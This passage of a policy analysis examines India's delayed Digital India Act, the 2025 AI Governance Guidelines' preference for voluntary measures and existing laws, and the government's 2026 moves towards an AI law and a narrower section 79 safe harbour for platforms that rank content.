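By December 2025 the government was giving a different kind of reason. Krishnan said it preferred to rely on existing laws for AI unless new ones were absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations, will use DPDP Act* (2025). He was talking about AI, not the Digital India Act as a whole. Still, the ministry had listed emerging technology among the IT Act's failings in 2023 and had not amended the IT Act to address it since.

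The pace of AI development has become another reason for delay. In December 2026 MeitY cited developments in advanced models to explain why a consultation paper was late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). On 8 October, Vaishnaw had promised the paper within a month. In 2023 the ministry had planned to deal with the pace of change by passing an Act of general principles and putting the details in rules that it could update.

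Other explanations are inferences. The best supported is that amending existing law was easier. Mohanty and Sahu reported in 2024 that MeitY was considering amendments to the IT Act because they would take less time than a new statute. Changing the rules was faster still. In April 2024, during the general election, IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association, relayed a report that the next government planned to deal with AI misinformation and deepfakes by amending rules. MeitY did so in February 2026. Once it could address the most visible problem through rules, it had less reason to spend time in Parliament on the others.

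Chandrasekhar's departure probably also mattered. He made most of the public promises about the Act, and the slides listed the junior minister first in the team that would prepare it. But Vaishnaw outranked him and stayed, so the government could have continued with the bill if it had been a priority.

The Act's breadth may also have delayed it. Besides platforms and AI, MeitY wanted it to cover online competition, children's safety, cybersecurity and digital government, and Chandrasekhar acknowledged that competition law might have to change too. A bill that broad needs agreement from several ministries. Some of the pressure for it was also easing, because two of the four planned measures had gone ahead in some form. Parliament passed the data protection statute and, in December 2023, replaced the penal code. No official has publicly given either the Act's breadth or Chandrasekhar's departure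 as a reason for the delay.

### What critics wanted from the Act and what they feared

The strongest complaint about the lack of a Digital India Act is that the IT Act's old definitions now have to cover new businesses. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI, and several experts agreed that the law on liability needed a significant update. So in 2024 many of them wanted a modern IT Act more than an AI statute. The parliamentary committee later went further, recommending exploring comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI.

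The 2023 consultations also gave people reasons to worry about the Act. The Leaflet reported that platforms might lose protection if they failed to identify or trace users when the government told them to. That would have made anonymous speech riskier, including for people who criticise officials. Chandrasekhar said in Bengaluru that no platform could violate users' fundamental right to speech, but he also wanted the law to address the "weaponisation of disinformation". These aims conflicted, and a platform under pressure to meet both would have had to guess which posts the government considered disinformation.

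The other main fear was that Parliament would pass an Act with little detail and leave the ministry to decide the substance. Chandrasekhar more or less confirmed this when he told the consultation that the aim was to respond quickly through regulations and avoid the "painful process" of legislating every time. The Leaflet found this worrying because the government had twice recently made controversial changes to the IT Rules.

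This fear looks better founded after the fact-check case. If Parliament had passed a Digital India Act that gave the government broad power to make rules on misinformation, the government could have answered the objection that the fact-check rule went beyond its parent Act, and Kamra would have had only the constitutional arguments.

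## The AI Governance Guidelines and the turn towards a dedicated law

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI, made up of officials and outside experts, under its principal scientific adviser. While the Digital India Act stalled, a subcommittee of the group wrote the January 2025 draft report on how India should govern AI. The report drew more than 2,500 submissions, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review them and write the final version, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

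Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the drafting committee. Its members included MeitY officials, a technology lawyer, the co-founder of a software think tank and Debjani Ghosh, a former president of Nasscom, the software industry's main trade body. Another member, Amlan Mohanty, had co-written the 2024 Carnegie India study that advised against regulating the underlying technology, so the committee's similar conclusion does not independently support that advice. The membership list includes nobody from a consumer or digital rights group.

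### Why the committee saw no need for an AI law

The committee wanted each regulator to govern the uses of AI in its own sector, not the underlying technology. It concluded that a separate law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks", arguing mainly that existing laws already cover many of the harms people can do with AI. An annex matches harms to statutes. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person may be guilty of cheating by personation under section 66D of the IT Act, and a company that exaggerates how well its AI product works may break consumer law. The committee thought these laws most needed prompt and consistent enforcement.

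The committee also worried that heavy rules would burden a young industry, and it expected AI to bring large gains in areas such as farming, health care and education. It adapted its seven principles from a report for the central bank, and one of them is "Innovation over Restraint".

The annex is less convincing on hiring. It lists four statutes as protection against discrimination by recruitment software, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against disadvantaged castes and tribes. None of them obviously helps an applicant whom the software rejects because of religion, age or home region. Even an applicant protected by one of these statutes would first have to find out the reason for the rejection, and the committee left most disclosure to voluntary reports by companies.

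### The gaps it admitted

The committee considered existing law incomplete. It called for an urgent review of the statutes and wanted the IT Act "suitably amended". It found it unclear how the Act's definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate material from a prompt or autonomously, and thought section 79 protection would probably not extend to many of them. The government was less definite eight months later, when Prasada told Parliament that whether the protection applies depends on what the service does, as Outlook India's *Generative AI Safe Harbour Status Dependent On Function* (2026) reported.

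If these systems have no safe harbour, the law still has to settle who is liable when one causes harm. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool that a start-up built on another company's model, and the tool misreads a scan. The IT Act does not set out separate roles for the model's developer, the start-up and the hospital. The committee favoured "graded" liability, in which each company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. This principle is sensible, but it leaves open who must prove carelessness and who pays if everyone was careful and the tool still failed.

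Other gaps were in laws that MeitY does not administer. Copyright exceptions may not cover commercial AI training, and the committee suggested that a separate government panel on copyright consider an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The committee also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because software that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. It saw a conflict between how developers train models and the data protection principle that companies should use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for.

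The committee recommended targeted amendments for all of these. Its action plan called for identifying gaps in the short term, amending laws in the medium term, and adopting new laws for "emerging risks" in the long term, so it left room for an AI law from the start. The plan gave no dates for any of these stages.

### Voluntary measures and new bodies

The committee relied on companies' cooperation for much of the rest. It asked them to publish reports on the risks of their systems, set up complaint channels and follow codes of practice, such as Nasscom's existing playbook for AI developers. In return, the government could offer certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials with some legal immunity. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report failures without fear of penalties.

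The committee put particular hope in "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. Its main example was a consent system from the financial sector that developers could adapt for AI training. A person's permission takes the form of a digital token, and a company can use that person's data only as the token allows. The committee acknowledged that such a system could make models perform worse and would do little to control how people use a model after training.

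The committee also listed loss of control over AI systems among the main risks. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic cut-offs where people react too slowly, as in high-speed trading.

To coordinate all this, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the principal scientific adviser and advised by a panel of experts. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Regulators such as the central bank would keep the power to enforce the law, and neither the group nor the institute could itself fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The government set up a governance group in April 2026.

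The Guidelines do not bind companies. The committee recommended that the government "mandate" complaint systems, but that would require a rule or a statute. It also advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary, which in effect rejected the permission requirement MeitY had briefly tried to impose in March 2024. The proposal to tie safe harbour to compliance with advisories could give some of this advice legal force, but only for intermediaries, and only if MeitY reissued it as a code of practice or similar document.

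### Was it much ado about nothing?

Krishnan presented the lack of binding rules as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Sinha (2025), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argued in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that the Guidelines offered little beyond industry self-regulation. Sinha wrote that the committee had said very little about accountability and liability, and that the main achievement was to give the government a framework to show at its AI summit in February 2026.

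The committee's best argument for voluntary measures is that they can change as fast as the technology and can supply evidence for binding rules later. India had little systematic data on AI harms, so a detailed statute in 2025 would have rested partly on guesswork. But companies with problems to hide are the least likely to report them voluntarily, and certificates mostly benefit companies that were already careful.

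Sinha is most persuasive on enforcement. If the main problem is that regulators are slow to apply existing laws, telling them to do so will help little unless they also get staff, money or deadlines. Sinha also points out that the committee largely avoided the issue of facial recognition in public services. Industry codes are a weak remedy there because the government itself is the user.

The criticism on liability is a little too harsh. The committee identified the problem with section 79 quite precisely, though it left the solution to others.

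### Can amendments fill the gaps?

Parliament can legally regulate AI by amending the IT Act, without passing a separate AI statute. An amending Act goes through the same two Houses as a new Act and can also create duties, fines and regulators. For example, it could add definitions of "developer" and "deployer" to the IT Act.

Few amendments have followed. The commerce ministry's copyright panel, which the drafters were relying on, finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared the second paper by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). It was also still unclear who counts as an intermediary, because MeitY's February amendment to the IT Rules could not settle the question.

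Some gaps also have no obvious statute to amend. For example, the IT Act does not require developers of powerful models to test them before release, and the central bank and the insurance regulator supervise financial companies, not AI laboratories. Parliament could add a chapter on testing to the IT Act, but that chapter would effectively be an AI law. Amendments suit narrow problems, such as copyright exceptions or sex selection, much better than duties that apply to AI developers in every sector.

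### How the government changed its mind

The government defended the committee's position for several months. On 19 December 2025, it told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law across sectors at that stage because it could rely on existing laws and regulators, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

In June 2026 Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that a new legal framework might be required because the IT Act long predates the rapid rise of AI. He said that discussions with industry were under way. Krishnan went further on 3 July, saying that "the time is getting right" for AI regulation. According to The Pioneer, he said that officials could prepare draft legislation, but he would not predict when it might appear. He did not announce that the ministry had begun writing a bill.

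On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called safety the most important point and gave deepfakes as his main example. But he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, a position still close to the Guidelines.

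He took a firmer position on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes adds that he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI rapidly, but set out no draft duties for them. He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and asked the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. By then he was promising the consultation paper in the "coming weeks".

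He had first promised a paper within a month, but none had appeared when that month ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

Deepfakes are the weakest of the officials' reasons for a new law, because the IT Rules already address them more directly than any other AI problem, and Krishnan said in July that existing provisions had so far been adequate to deal with them. The age of the IT Act is a better reason, but MeitY had already complained about it in 2023, so it does not explain why officials want a new law now. The claim that risks have crossed a threshold is the most consistent with the Guidelines, since the committee had rejected a law only on its "current assessment" of risk. But Vaishnaw did not say what had changed that assessment, so it is hard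 to tell which risks the new law is supposed to reduce.

### Three possible changes to the law

Officials and news reports sometimes discuss an AI law together with two other changes that would have quite different effects.

| Possible change | What it could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated AI law | Place duties on developers and users of AI in any sector | MeitY has delayed the consultation paper |
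| A revised IT Act | Settle who counts as an intermediary and who is liable for AI systems | The drafting committee recommended it in 2025; no bill has followed |
| A narrower section 79 | Remove safe harbour from platforms that rank users' content | Officials are in early discussions |

Only a dedicated law or a very broad revision of the IT Act is likely to cover the loan-scoring and hiring systems that fall outside the IT Rules. Vaishnaw's mention of banking and insurance suggests that he may want a law that broad, but such a law could overlap with what the regulators for those industries already do. A narrower revision of the IT Act could settle the status of chatbots much sooner if the government did not wait for agreement on everything else.

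In August 2026 a parliamentary committee welcomed the government's amendments on synthetic content and wanted the government to examine licensing for AI content creators, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). Such a licence would conflict with the drafting committee's advice and would probably need a statute. It would also restrict who may speak, not just what they may publish, so it would face a serious challenge under Article 19. The Week describes the amendments as proposals, but MeitY had brought rules on the same points into force in February, so the parliamentary committee's review seems to have lagged behind the ministry's rule-making.

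In August, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and IT, chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the ruling BJP, also recommended withdrawing protection from platforms, Free Press Journal reports. The committee plans to review 17 subjects in 2026–27, including AI safety and deepfakes, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026).

### The plan to end safe harbour for platforms that rank content

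In November the government began to consider something close to what Dubey's committee wanted. A senior official told Business Standard that a platform is no longer "just a pipeline" if it uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt only services that carry messages between users without interfering. Free Press Journal, citing the Indian Express, reported a slightly wider exemption that would also cover internet providers and telecom companies. Officials expect the change to take time because they would have to consult on it and Parliament would have to amend the IT Act.

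The official's argument has some basis in section 79, which protects an intermediary only if it does not select who receives the information. A platform arguably does select the recipients when its software decides which users will see a video. Platforms can reply, as Business Standard notes, that users still create the content and the company only provides the infrastructure for sharing it. Both descriptions are partly true. A platform that recommends a defamatory video to a million people adds to the harm in a way that a web host does not, but it has no practical way to judge every video before recommending it.

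The word "suppress" is also a problem, because platforms suppress posts when they filter spam or make a doubtful video harder to find. The IT Rules even require large platforms to use automated tools to look for some kinds of unlawful content. If suppression alone ended their protection, platforms could lose it for trying to limit harm. Parliament would need to distinguish ranking that increases a platform's audience from moderation that the law encourages.

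Officials also cited child safety, asking who is responsible if an algorithm shows explicit content to someone under 18. Free Press Journal, again relaying The Indian Express, lists political reasons too. Some in the establishment worried that algorithms had at times favoured opposition messages over official ones, and that Instagram had helped mobilise support for student protests in July. The same month, MeitY summoned Meta executives after Facebook briefly withheld, in India, a video by the prime minister. If these episodes are driving the plan, platforms might respond by showing users less criticism of the government, even if the amendment never mentions politics.

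The government is also likely to propose letting people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. An official told Business Standard that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order. This seems to conflict with the IT Rules, which already let the person shown complain to the platform and, since February, give it two hours to act. If platforms are ignoring these complaints, penalizing them would help more than adding another complaint procedure.

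The Supreme Court's order of 15 October reportedly influenced the government's thinking on section 79, but it gives the plan only limited support. The judges wanted proportionate penalties, including fines, with the loss of safe harbour as a last resort. Under the plan, the largest platforms would lose safe harbour because of how they work, even if they had broken no rules. Parliament would then have to give MeitY another way to enforce its rules, as it would have under the 2023 idea of abolishing safe harbour.
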